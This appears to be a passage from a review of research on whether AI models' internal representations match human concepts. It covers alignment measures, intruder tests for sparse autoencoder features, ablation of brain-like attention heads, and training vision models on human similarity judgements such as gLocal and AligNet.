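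Larger models tend to have more and wider layers, and both raise the score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They used 1,024 pictures with matching text and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity to the vision models rose with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
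|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and calculates how many appear in both models' lists. About 1% would match by chance, regardless of layer width, so calibration changes the score little.

The models agreed about which items are close neighbours but not about the distances between them, even at short range. For example, two models might both place a wolf and a fox among the ten items nearest to a dog but disagree about how close they are. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with large enough video models. They call their revised claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

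They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. The results do not rule out some convergence in overall structure, because a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. Some models also had eight times as many activations as items, which makes real agreement hard to distinguish from chance. Repeating the test with many more items would give a clearer answer.

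Agreement between models also would not establish the Platonic conclusion that they have discovered the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that independently trained systems share a structure but reject that conclusion. The shared structure could come from the methods that produce embeddings, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the training data originated. Only a comparison with human data can show whether models share this structure with people.

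### A checklist for reading a score

- Which items did the researchers use, and does the result hold for other reasonable choices?
- How well do the model and people agree within categories, such as among animals alone?
- Could another feature that varies with the categories, such as background or texture, produce the same similarities?
- What do an untrained network and a simple baseline score on the same measure and items, and what is the noise ceiling?
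- How many items are there compared with dimensions, and did the researchers correct for chance agreement?
- Did they choose the best layer, and if so, did they test it on new items or correct for the choice?
- If the study ranks models, could its test identify the right one when the answer is known?

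## Do the parts of a model that resemble human concepts do its work?

Most alignment scores compare whole layers or whole sets of answers. Researchers can also examine a single part of a model, such as a unit that responds to pictures of dogs. They can check whether people recognise what the part responds to, and whether the model needs it. A part can easily pass one check and fail the other.

### Spotting the intruder

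Tests of whether people can recognise a part's pattern go back to topic models, which sort words into groups that tend to occur in the same documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced one called word intrusion. As Mayhew (2013) describes it, researchers take a topic's five most probable words, add a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffle them. In an invented example, a person sees "goal", "league", "referee", "senate", "striker" and "match". If nearly everyone picks "senate" as the word that doesn't belong, the topic makes sense to people.

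Word intrusion resembles the THINGS odd-one-out task, which has no wrong answers and shows how people organise objects. In word intrusion, however, the researchers know which word is the intruder, so people's choices show whether they recognise the model's groups. Chang and colleagues found that topic models could be better at predicting unseen documents yet have less meaningful topics.

A similar test works for vision models. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw pictures that activated one of its units strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. (Each "unit" was really a group of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of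 a picture.)

When the examples were photographs, people were right 92% of the time, compared with about 50% when they saw no examples. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples, which a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Experts did no better than other participants. The 92% is close to a best case because the two photographs in each trial came from the extremes of the unit's activations.

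People can know which pictures activate a unit without knowing what in those pictures activates it. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' faces would have much the same top photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made two copies of a photograph and covered a different part of each with a plain square. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more.

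With 50 online participants in each group, accuracy was 60% with no examples and only 66 to 68% with examples, whether these were photographs, synthetic pictures or a mixture. People who can predict which pictures activate a unit most may therefore still be wrong about the cause. For example, they might think a unit detects wolves when it detects snow.

The units of larger models are not necessarily easier to recognise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 comparison of many networks, found no benefit from a bigger model, more training data, a different architecture or a different training method.

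### What a sparse autoencoder does

Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by describing a layer's activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are usually many more features than units, but no strength can be negative and nearly all are zero. The autoencoder is a small network with an encoder that turns activations into strengths and a decoder that turns the strengths back into activations. Training reduces the difference between the original activations and the reconstructed ones.

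An invented layer has two units and three features: "dog" in the direction (1, 0), "car" in the direction (0, 1) and "red" in the direction (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both dogs and red things, so the pictures that activate it most have no obvious common theme. Activations of (2.1, 2.1) could represent "dog" and "car" at strength 2.1 each, or "red" at strength 3. An autoencoder that allows only one active feature must use "red", because "dog" and "car" can each reproduce only one of the two activations.

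Like SPoSE, a sparse autoencoder finds sparse, non-negative dimensions, called features, but it fits them to activations rather than human judgements. Its training does not require the features to mean anything to people, so researchers have to test that separately. Many ask a language model to describe each feature and then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A poor prediction can mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that the description is bad.

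Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided the problem with an intruder test. They trained autoencoders on four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2, allowing 32 active features at a time. For each feature, they showed four short passages that activated it and one, the intruder, that did not. They highlighted the activating words in the four passages and random words in the intruder.

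Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, while guessing would score 20%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. When the passages came from the strongest activations, accuracy rose to 78%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, was less accurate than people but tended to do well on the same features (a correlation of 0.84). The study's main weakness is that Paulo and Belrose were themselves the human judges.

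An intruder can also stand out for the wrong reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of features in a protein model, marked the active positions in five stretches of protein. The judge found the intruder in 48% of trials where only the intruder had an unusual number of marks, and in 32% of the other trials.

A feature that passes a fair intruder test may still be only partly understood. If a description captured a feature fully, researchers could replace the feature's real strengths with strengths predicted from the description, and the model would work almost as well. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt to do this had mostly negative results.

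### Matching features between models

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to ask whether two models have the same features. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that such studies often use the same words for two different properties:

- **Translation:** D₂(E₁(x₁)) ≈ x₂
- **Concept consistency:** E₁(x₁) ≈ E₂(x₂)

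Here x₁ and x₂ are the two models' activations for the same picture, E₁ and E₂ are their encoders, and D₂ is the second model's decoder. Translation means the first model's features can reconstruct the second model's activations. Concept consistency means the picture activates the same-numbered features equally strongly in both models. The two differ much as fitting a map between two embeddings differs from matching them dimension by dimension.

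Under ideal conditions, each property implies the other, but real autoencoders can have one without the other. Suppose dogs activate feature 7 in one model and feature 12 in a second. If the second model's decoder turns either feature into that model's activations for a dog, translation works perfectly, even though no dog activates the same feature in both models.

Either property can hold for each picture or only for the overall distribution of activations, which is a much weaker requirement. For example, if a collection has as many pictures of dogs as of cats, swapping the two may leave the distribution almost unchanged.

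Dhimoila and colleagues tested these distinctions on three vision models. They scored each property partly by training a simple classifier on one model's features and checking whether it still worked on another's.

| What the autoencoders' training rewarded, besides reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 |
| Translation of each picture | 0.73 | 0.22 |
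| Consistency for each picture | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, for each picture | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, for distributions only | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both, for distributions and for one picture in 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Researchers who want both properties therefore need to train for both, but a few matched pictures are enough.

To check whether people could see these matches, Dhimoila et al. recruited eight colleagues and relatives, who completed 2,063 trials. Each trial showed the photographs that most activated a feature in one model, and participants chose which of two other sets looked more similar to them. One set was for the feature with the same number in the other model, and the other was for a random feature.

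People chose the matching feature 51.7% of the time when training had not aligned the models, which is close to guessing. With aligned training, they chose it 58.6% of the time for features that transferred badly between models and 66.5% of the time for those that transferred well. The score reflects something people can see, but they missed a third of the matches it rated highly. The study took features only from models, so it does not test whether those features match people's own concepts.

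### Removing the parts that resemble brain activity

Researchers can test whether a model needs a part by removing it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. It tests whether the heads whose activity is most similar to human brain activity on a task are also the ones a model needs for that task.

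The task was to complete a pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In an earlier experiment, people saw icons arranged in eight such patterns while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Pinier and colleagues took the signals from 17 electrodes at the front of the head, beginning at each moment when a person's eyes landed on an icon. They averaged these signals for each pattern and calculated how much the averages differed within each of the 28 pairs of patterns.

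Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters did the same task with words or symbols in place of icons. Each prompt included three solved examples. Pinier and colleagues then ranked every head in three ways:

- **Similarity to the brain:** they used RSA to compare the head's outputs for the eight patterns with the human signals.
- **Representation of the pattern:** they tested whether the head's outputs depended on the pattern itself and stayed similar when the words changed from English to German or the answer format changed.
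- **Effect on the answer:** they took the head's output from prompts with an intact pattern, inserted it into prompts with a scrambled one, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

Heads that were more similar to the brain had hardly any more effect on the answer. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. Similarity to the brain correlated somewhat more with representing the pattern, averaging 0.10 but ranging from −0.20 to 0.33. This correlation was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

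The researchers then removed heads in order from the top of each ranking by setting their outputs to zero. Removing enough heads of any kind harms a model, so they compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Ranking | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
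| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to the brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The figure of 42.6 points is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on this task. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found a similar result on another task with abstract rules. Removing the heads with the largest measured effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing heads at random did so only after almost all of them were gone.

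Comparing the brain-like heads with randomly chosen heads is a better test. Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they have some use. But similarity to the brain is a poor way to find the heads that a model depends on most.

Nine of the 20 most brain-like heads in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters, gave extra weight to a symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads and found many more in all 17 models. Across the patterns, novelty heads tended to give weight to the positions that people looked at (an average correlation of 0.37).

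But removing novelty heads did less damage, on average, than removing random ones. When the researchers removed 800 novelty heads from the largest Llama model, 16% of its total, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. Novelty heads did not prove important on eight other tasks either.

The match with people's gaze may have arisen because people were looking at the answer, rather than because of novelty. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, and the match was much closer for these patterns (0.47) than for the other three (0.12).

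Another group of heads gave extra weight to repeated symbols, and removing them did more harm than removing random heads. In the Llama model, removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads. The model therefore still had the information but used it less successfully.

A small drop in performance after removing heads does not prove that those heads normally do nothing, because other heads may take over. The random heads also came from any layer, and removing heads may do more harm in some layers than in others. The human signals reflect eye movements and attention as well as reasoning, and other brain measurements might pick out different heads. Pinier and colleagues also mention research in which language models trained to be bad at predicting brain activity became worse at other tasks. The two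 results are compatible because changing a whole model through training is very different from removing a few of its heads.

### The same information, organised differently

Two networks can have identical similarity structures but distribute the computation differently across their units. In an invented example, two six-unit networks each recognise three handwritten digits.

| | Network with specialised units | Network with mixed units |
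|---|---|---|
| Activations for a 1 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 |
| Activations for a 2 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 |
| Activations for a 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Distance between any two digits | 6 | 6 |

CKA and Procrustes alignment would give a perfect score because all the distances are the same in both networks. But in the first network, the units form three identical pairs, and each pair responds to one digit. In the second, no two units respond alike, and half of them respond to two digits.

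*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between decoding and encoding. Comparing the table's rows shows which digits produce similar activations, and so what another system could read out, or decode, from those activations. Comparing the columns shows which units respond similarly, and so how the network encodes the digits. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment compare only the rows.

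Bertram and colleagues created such a difference deliberately. They trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For 20 of them, they added a term to the training that made units preferring the same digit respond more similarly. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of digits correctly.

| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
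| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row uses a Gromov-Wasserstein comparison, which suits this case because nobody knows in advance which units correspond across networks. Only this measure, of the four, detected the change. The clustered networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit and did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits (28% correct versus 32%).

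In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons reproduced nearly all the similarity structure of the full set. A high score can therefore come from a small, unrepresentative part of a system.

Bertram and colleagues conclude only that RSA and CKA measure what another system could read from the activations, not that they are invalid. They also do not claim that grouping units by their responses reveals which ones cause a network's answers. Their method needs recordings from individual units or neurons, so it cannot compare a model with an embedding fitted to people's odd-one-out choices.

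Networks with the same activations can also learn differently. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that when two tasks have identical activations but separate sets of labels, training can change the output layer in completely unrelated ways.

### Searching for disagreement

VGG-16 often made the same odd-one-out choices as people while relying on different dimensions. Ordinary pictures may not reveal such differences, so some researchers create pictures that do.

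*Controversial stimuli*, published in 2019, proposes generating images that two models classify differently. For example, a program might start with random noise and change the pixels until one model is confident that the image shows a 3 and the other that it shows a 7. A person who labels the image can't agree with both models, so any answer is evidence against at least one of them. The researchers don't need to decide in advance what the image shows.

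People label controversial stimuli after the stimuli are made. With ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model, researchers must already know the right label and assume that the alteration hasn't changed it.

Golan and colleagues used the same idea to design the faces that separated their six networks. Faces chosen only to cover a wide range of differences had not separated the networks, even though people judged those faces very consistently.

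Researchers can also look for images that a model treats as equivalent but people do not. These are called model metamers, a term from colour vision research, where two different mixtures of light can look identical. A program makes one by adjusting noise until the activations at a chosen layer match those for a real photograph. If people see a dog in the photograph but only noise in the new image, the layer has discarded information that people need to recognise the dog.

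For example, a model that records only the average colour of a picture would treat a photograph and a scrambled copy of it as the same. It might still separate polar bears from tomatoes much as people do. An RSA score based on ordinary photographs could not reveal the problem, because none of them would be scrambled.

Controversial stimuli and metamers both test a model on images unlike those it learned from. A failure shows that the model and people differ, but the difference may rarely matter for ordinary pictures.

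### Do hard tasks force systems to become alike?

All these results suggest that systems can match in one way and differ in others. Yamins and Nayebi argue that systems have less room to differ as tasks get harder. Their argument develops the contravariance principle, from earlier work by Cao and Yamins, which holds that there are fewer ways to do a harder task, so any two systems that succeed at it must be more alike. For example, many different networks might be able to tell black pictures from white ones, but far fewer could recognise a thousand kinds of object.

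Their theorem about matching units, which requires exact linear maps between two networks at two successive layers, makes this more precise:

share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the first network's earlier layer, and m is the fewest units a network of that design can use at that layer and still do the task well enough. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 800, at least 80% of the units must have a match in the other network. If the task requires only 100, the theorem guarantees matches for only 10%.

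Another result, the zippering theorem, shows that if the networks agree at the final layer, the agreement almost always extends back through the earlier layers, one at a time. If the networks differed in an earlier layer that the task needed, the later layers would generally carry the difference forward, and the outputs would not match.

The zippering theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The networks have no redundant units.
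- A linear map relates their final layers.
- Their units are of one of two common types.
- Training does not lead to certain exceptional settings of the weights. These are infinitely rare among all possible settings, but training does not choose settings at random.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, in which a small mismatch at the final layer allows only a limited mismatch in earlier layers. They have not calculated the constants in these bounds for real networks, so it is not yet clear how much agreement the theorems guarantee in practice.

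The theorems do not automatically apply to RSA or CKA, because both scores are sensitive to duplicate units. Suppose a network has one unit for "animal" and one for "brown". Its activations are (2, 1) for a brown dog, (2, 0) for a white cat and (0, 1) for a brown car. The distance from the dog is 1 to the cat and 2 to the car. If another network has nine copies of the "brown" unit, the distance to the cat grows to 3 while the distance to the car stays at 2, so the car is now closer. A linear map can ignore the extra copies, but they change the distances that RSA compares.

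Yamins and Nayebi prove that the table RSA uses is the sum of two parts. The first part reflects what the task requires, and hard tasks force it to match across networks. The second part comes from duplicate units and similar features that do not matter for the task, and it can be large enough to dominate the comparison. They describe ways to remove this second part and prove similar results for linear CKA. Recording from an unrepresentative sample of neurons can distort the scores in the same way as duplicate units.

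A low RSA or CKA score therefore does not prove that two networks solve a task differently. A very high CKA score is more informative because it guarantees that the networks' representations match closely under Procrustes alignment with scaling.

On this basis, Yamins and Nayebi suggest that researchers focus less on finding the right measure and more on using hard, natural tasks. They also predict that, among networks that do a task well, fitted linear maps should be better than RSA or CKA at predicting similar behaviour. An earlier study found the reverse, but they think this is because it included many poorly performing networks with random filters.

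The digit experiment is consistent with the contravariance principle. Recognising digits is easy, so many solutions should exist. Bertram and colleagues had to add a special term to the training to produce the clustered solutions, and without that term the networks organised their units in similar ways.

The experiment on attention heads is harder to reconcile with the assumption that networks have no redundant parts, because the Llama model lost only eight points of accuracy without 800 of its heads. Those heads may be needed for something else the model learned, but Pinier and colleagues found no such role in their other tests. Yamins and Nayebi expect networks trained on demanding tasks to use a large share of their units, but acknowledge that researchers still need to measure this.

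In a transformer, the theorem about matching units applies inside the components but not to the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. Researchers often use this running total when they compare a transformer's layers with human data.

The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task, but people do not learn concepts by predicting the next token or by sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker agreement between systems that learn different tasks from the same world, as in the Platonic representation hypothesis, and they have no theorem that guarantees it.

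## What changes when a model is trained on human similarity judgements?

If it matters whether a model's similarity structure matches people's, making the match closer should improve something else. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because models that match people better also differ in design and training data. Some researchers have therefore trained models on human judgements and checked what else changed. This is a better test, but such training can alter a model in other ways, so the results depend heavily on the controls.

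### A linear map that spoiled the detail

The simplest method leaves the network as it is and adds a linear map after its last layer. If x is the list of activations for a picture, the map replaces it with Wx + b. Training sets W and b so that the new similarities predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS.

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that transforming a model's representations with a map fitted to human similarity judgements raised the match with people but damaged the representations. Most THINGS trials compare objects from different broad categories, so fitting the map to them does not train it to keep two beagles closer together than a beagle and a poodle. When the researchers applied the map to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12% kept the same nearest neighbour.

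Two penalties solved most of the problem. One keeps W close to a matrix that only rescales the activations. The other penalises changes to a picture's close neighbours. In the version with both penalties, called gLocal, 76% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The table shows the results for one CLIP model.

| | Original | Map without the penalties | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with people's THINGS choices | 47% | 60% | 60% |
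| Average accuracy after five labelled examples per category | 68% | 48% | 70% |
| Average score for detecting unusual pictures | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The two maps match human judgements equally well, but a classifier trained on a few examples is 22 percentage points more accurate with one than with the other. A THINGS score therefore doesn't show whether a model retains its finer distinctions.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to triplets with deliberately wrong answers. This either changed nothing or made the representations much less useful, so adding an arbitrary map does not produce the benefit. However, gLocal gave no consistent benefit to models trained only on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that a linear map can bring out only distinctions that a network already represents.

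### How AligNet works

AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025, changes the whole network without training it directly on THINGS, whose judgements cover only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models overfit to so few pictures and forget many of their earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two models directly on THINGS, the models nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. They also predicted new THINGS choices less well than the AligNet versions did.

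AligNet instead uses the human data to build a teacher, which then judges many more pictures:

1. **Fit the teacher.** The researchers freeze SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on captioned pictures, and fit a linear map from its representations to the THINGS judgements. For each triplet, the map has to reproduce the probabilities that VICE assigns to the three possible pairs, instead of one person's choice. The teacher therefore also learns which triplets are close calls. Its match with people rises from 44% to 62%, against a ceiling of 67%.
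2. **Cluster ImageNet.** They run about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and use k-means to group those with similar representations.
3. **Create triplets.** A program draws two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, ten million times. The teacher gives a probability for each of the three pairs, known as a soft label.
4. **Train the students.** The researchers adjust the weights of other vision models until their probabilities come close to the teacher's.

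The training reduces this cost, with the first part averaged over the triplets:

cost = Σ p ln(p / q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs. The second part penalises moving the student's weights θ away from their original values θ₀, which helps to preserve what the student learned earlier.

In an invented example, the teacher is given a fox, a cat and a starfish. It assigns a probability of 0.80 to pairing the fox with the cat, 0.15 to the fox with the starfish and 0.05 to the cat with the starfish. A hard label would record only that the starfish is the odd one out. If the student's probabilities for the same pairs are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the first part of the loss is 0.58. If they change to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it falls to 0.03.

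### What improved

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained seven student models, including image classifiers, models that had learned from unlabelled photographs and models that had learned from captions. On the coarse triplets in Levels, which compare three different categories, the students scored 66 to 69% after training, up from 57% or less. Scores on fine distinctions rose less, to between 59 and 63%, and DINOv1 did not improve on these.

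The students' coarse scores are above the human agreement figure of 62%, but this does not mean their judgements are more humanlike than people's. Levels compares a model with the majority choice, which favours typical answers, and AligNet's teacher had learned typical answers from the pooled choices of more than 12,000 people.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

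The researchers then tested the students on ordinary vision tasks:

- **Learning from one example:** accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.
- **Unfamiliar members of a category:** in the BREEDS tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. All the models improved.
- **Misleading photographs:** ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models tend to mislabel and people find easier. All the models in the main comparison improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

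Eight of the 40 one-example comparisons did not improve, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions such as sketches. For the newer SigLIP2, the effect on such unusual pictures was negligible or harmful. *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, therefore overstates the results by claiming that the models show no loss in performance.

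### What the controls rule out

The students might have improved without any human judgements, because they learned from a powerful teacher. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP model as the teacher, leaving out the map fitted to THINGS. The table shows the scores on coarse triplets.

| Student | Before training | Teacher without human judgements | Teacher with human judgements |
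|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (image classifier) | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| CapPa (caption writer) | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| SigLIP-B | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |

The human judgements clearly contributed to the closer match with people. They contributed much less to the improvement in learning from one example. Most of that improvement also appeared with the ordinary teacher, and the human judgements added a small but statistically significant amount.

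In a further experiment, the researchers selected 200 pairs of photographs that one version of ViT-B represented as much more similar than the other version did. Both photographs in each pair came from the same category. When 49 people rated how similar the contents of each pair were, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version trained with human judgements and at −0.12 with those from the other version. However, the researchers had told people to ignore superficial visual features, so the test would penalise a model that used colour or style, even if people sometimes use them too.

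Students trained on triplets of photographs drawn at random from ImageNet were much worse at learning from one example. Triplets with two photographs from one ImageNet category and a third from another worked as well as those based on the teacher's clusters, so some of the benefit comes from practice at telling groups apart.

For BREEDS, the evidence that human judgements helped is less direct. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some students outperformed their teacher on one of the four tests, which would be surprising if they had only copied its skills. But the tests measure much the same broad grouping that the triplets teach. A network that started from random weights and learned only from AligNet's triplets did about as well as the other students on two of the tests. But it reached only about 27% accuracy on ImageNet after one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model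 of the same size, so human-like broad structure does not replace ordinary training.

These results suggest that a closer match is useful, but only a modest benefit can be traced to the human judgements. The larger gains come from the AligNet procedure as a whole.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used brain scans instead of judgements. They trained vision models to match the structure of people's brain responses to 150 categories of object, then tested the models on 50 others. The match with THINGS choices rose from 44% to 50%, although none of those choices were used in training. A CLIP model also became about 20% better at learning to separate living from non-living things after one example of each. Making a model larger did not similarly improve its learning of broad categories. A DINOv2 model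 about 14 times the size of a small one was better at learning specific categories such as "swan" (86% against 75%) but slightly worse at broad ones such as "bird" (53% against 54%).

### Letting similarity depend on context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed representation, but people's judgements change with the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a component that adjusts the similarities to a context picture c:

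similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

A small network calculates the table A(c) from the context picture. If A(c) is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, the diagonal values act as weights on the dimensions, much like the shifting weights that defenders of spatial models use to answer Tversky's objections.

One of the study's examples uses a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. Without context, the model groups the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. When the context is a deer, both the person and the model leave out the canoe. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the cart at (0.6, 0.8) and the canoe at (0, 1). The dot product is 0.6 for dog and cart and 0.8 for cart and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal", the dot product for dog and cart rises to 1.2 while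 that for cart and canoe stays at 0.8, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

Born and colleagues compared three versions of each model: one with no further fitting, one with a linear map fitted to the new task, and one that also used the context.

| Model | No further fitting | Linear map | Linear map and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 39% | 46% | 54% |
| ViT after AligNet | 58% | 59% | 67% |
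| DINOv2 | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 58% | 60% | 69% |

Context improved the AligNet models about as much as the others, so AligNet had not already captured its effect.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because of how the triplets were made. In the original experiment, people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the central one. Born and colleagues combined those two with one of the six remaining pictures as the odd one out, and used the central picture as the context. A model could therefore do well just by finding the two pictures that most resemble the context, even if the context never changed how similar those two seemed to each other. The versions without context could not do this. Born and colleagues acknowledge that people never directly judged whether the two chosen pictures were alike. They also had only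 one person's answer to each trial, so some of the variation may be noise.

### Is a closer match always better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* for a U-shaped relationship, in which models that match people very well or very badly should learn from fewer examples than those in between.

Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a dog than to a car?", and the student uses the answers to place the object among those it already knows. If the two represent the objects differently, some answers are wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the share of such answers. The number of questions the student needs is then proportional to

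1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

This is 1 when no answers are wrong (ε = 0), 1.9 when a tenth are wrong, and 5.3 when a quarter are wrong. When half are wrong, the answers carry no information, so no number of questions is enough. When nine-tenths are wrong, the value is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them all.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this prediction on 491 vision models, using six sets of human similarity ratings. They gave each model between one and 80 labelled examples per category of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The models that best matched the human ratings learned best, those that matched least came next, and those in the middle did worst. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how well each model classified ImageNet. Results on ImageNet-A were similar. By one measure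 of alignment, the five closest models averaged 60% accuracy, the five in the middle 10% and the five furthest away 31%.

This is weaker support for the theory than it seems. In the theory, models learn worst when they agree with people on half of the comparisons, which is chance. Models below that point learn well only if they reliably give the opposite answer to people. But the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average model, not from chance. If even the least aligned models agreed with people more than half the time, the theory would predict that they learn worst. The type of network may explain the pattern better. For example, all the BEiT models had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

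Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had rated. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary. They also warn that moving a model from low to medium alignment could make it worse. AligNet does not seem to have caused this problem, perhaps because it brought even the least human-like classifiers to high alignment.

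The known drops in performance on vision tasks are mostly small, apart from the loss of detail caused by the first linear map. After gLocal, a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned pictures fell from 79.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.5% to 68.4% on textures, although it improved on broader categories. AligNet made DINOv1 worse at predicting which distorted image patches people find similar, a task that depends on fine visual detail.

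All these tests use pictures and categories that people chose, which favours human-like structure. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect such structure to be less useful for problems such as protein folding and drug design, where a model needs to capture physical laws that people's intuitions may not reflect, but they did not test this. They also caution that training on human judgements can pass on or even amplify people's social biases.

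### Learning what people value

An AI assistant that learns a person's values from feedback has to generalise from a few examples. If it takes some sweets and the person objects, it should also avoid stealing a bicycle. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied whether judging similarity as people do makes this kind of generalisation easier.

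In the simplest version of Wynn and colleagues' model, the agent knows the value of one action and predicts the value of another by multiplying the known value by the similarity between the two actions. If stealing sweets has a value of −2 and the agent gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.9, it predicts −1.8 and avoids the theft. With a similarity of 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and may steal a bicycle before learning how bad that is. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent's errors grow as its similarity judgements move away from the person's. Misjudging how similar new actions are to familiar ones does more harm than misjudging how similar the familiar ones are to each other.

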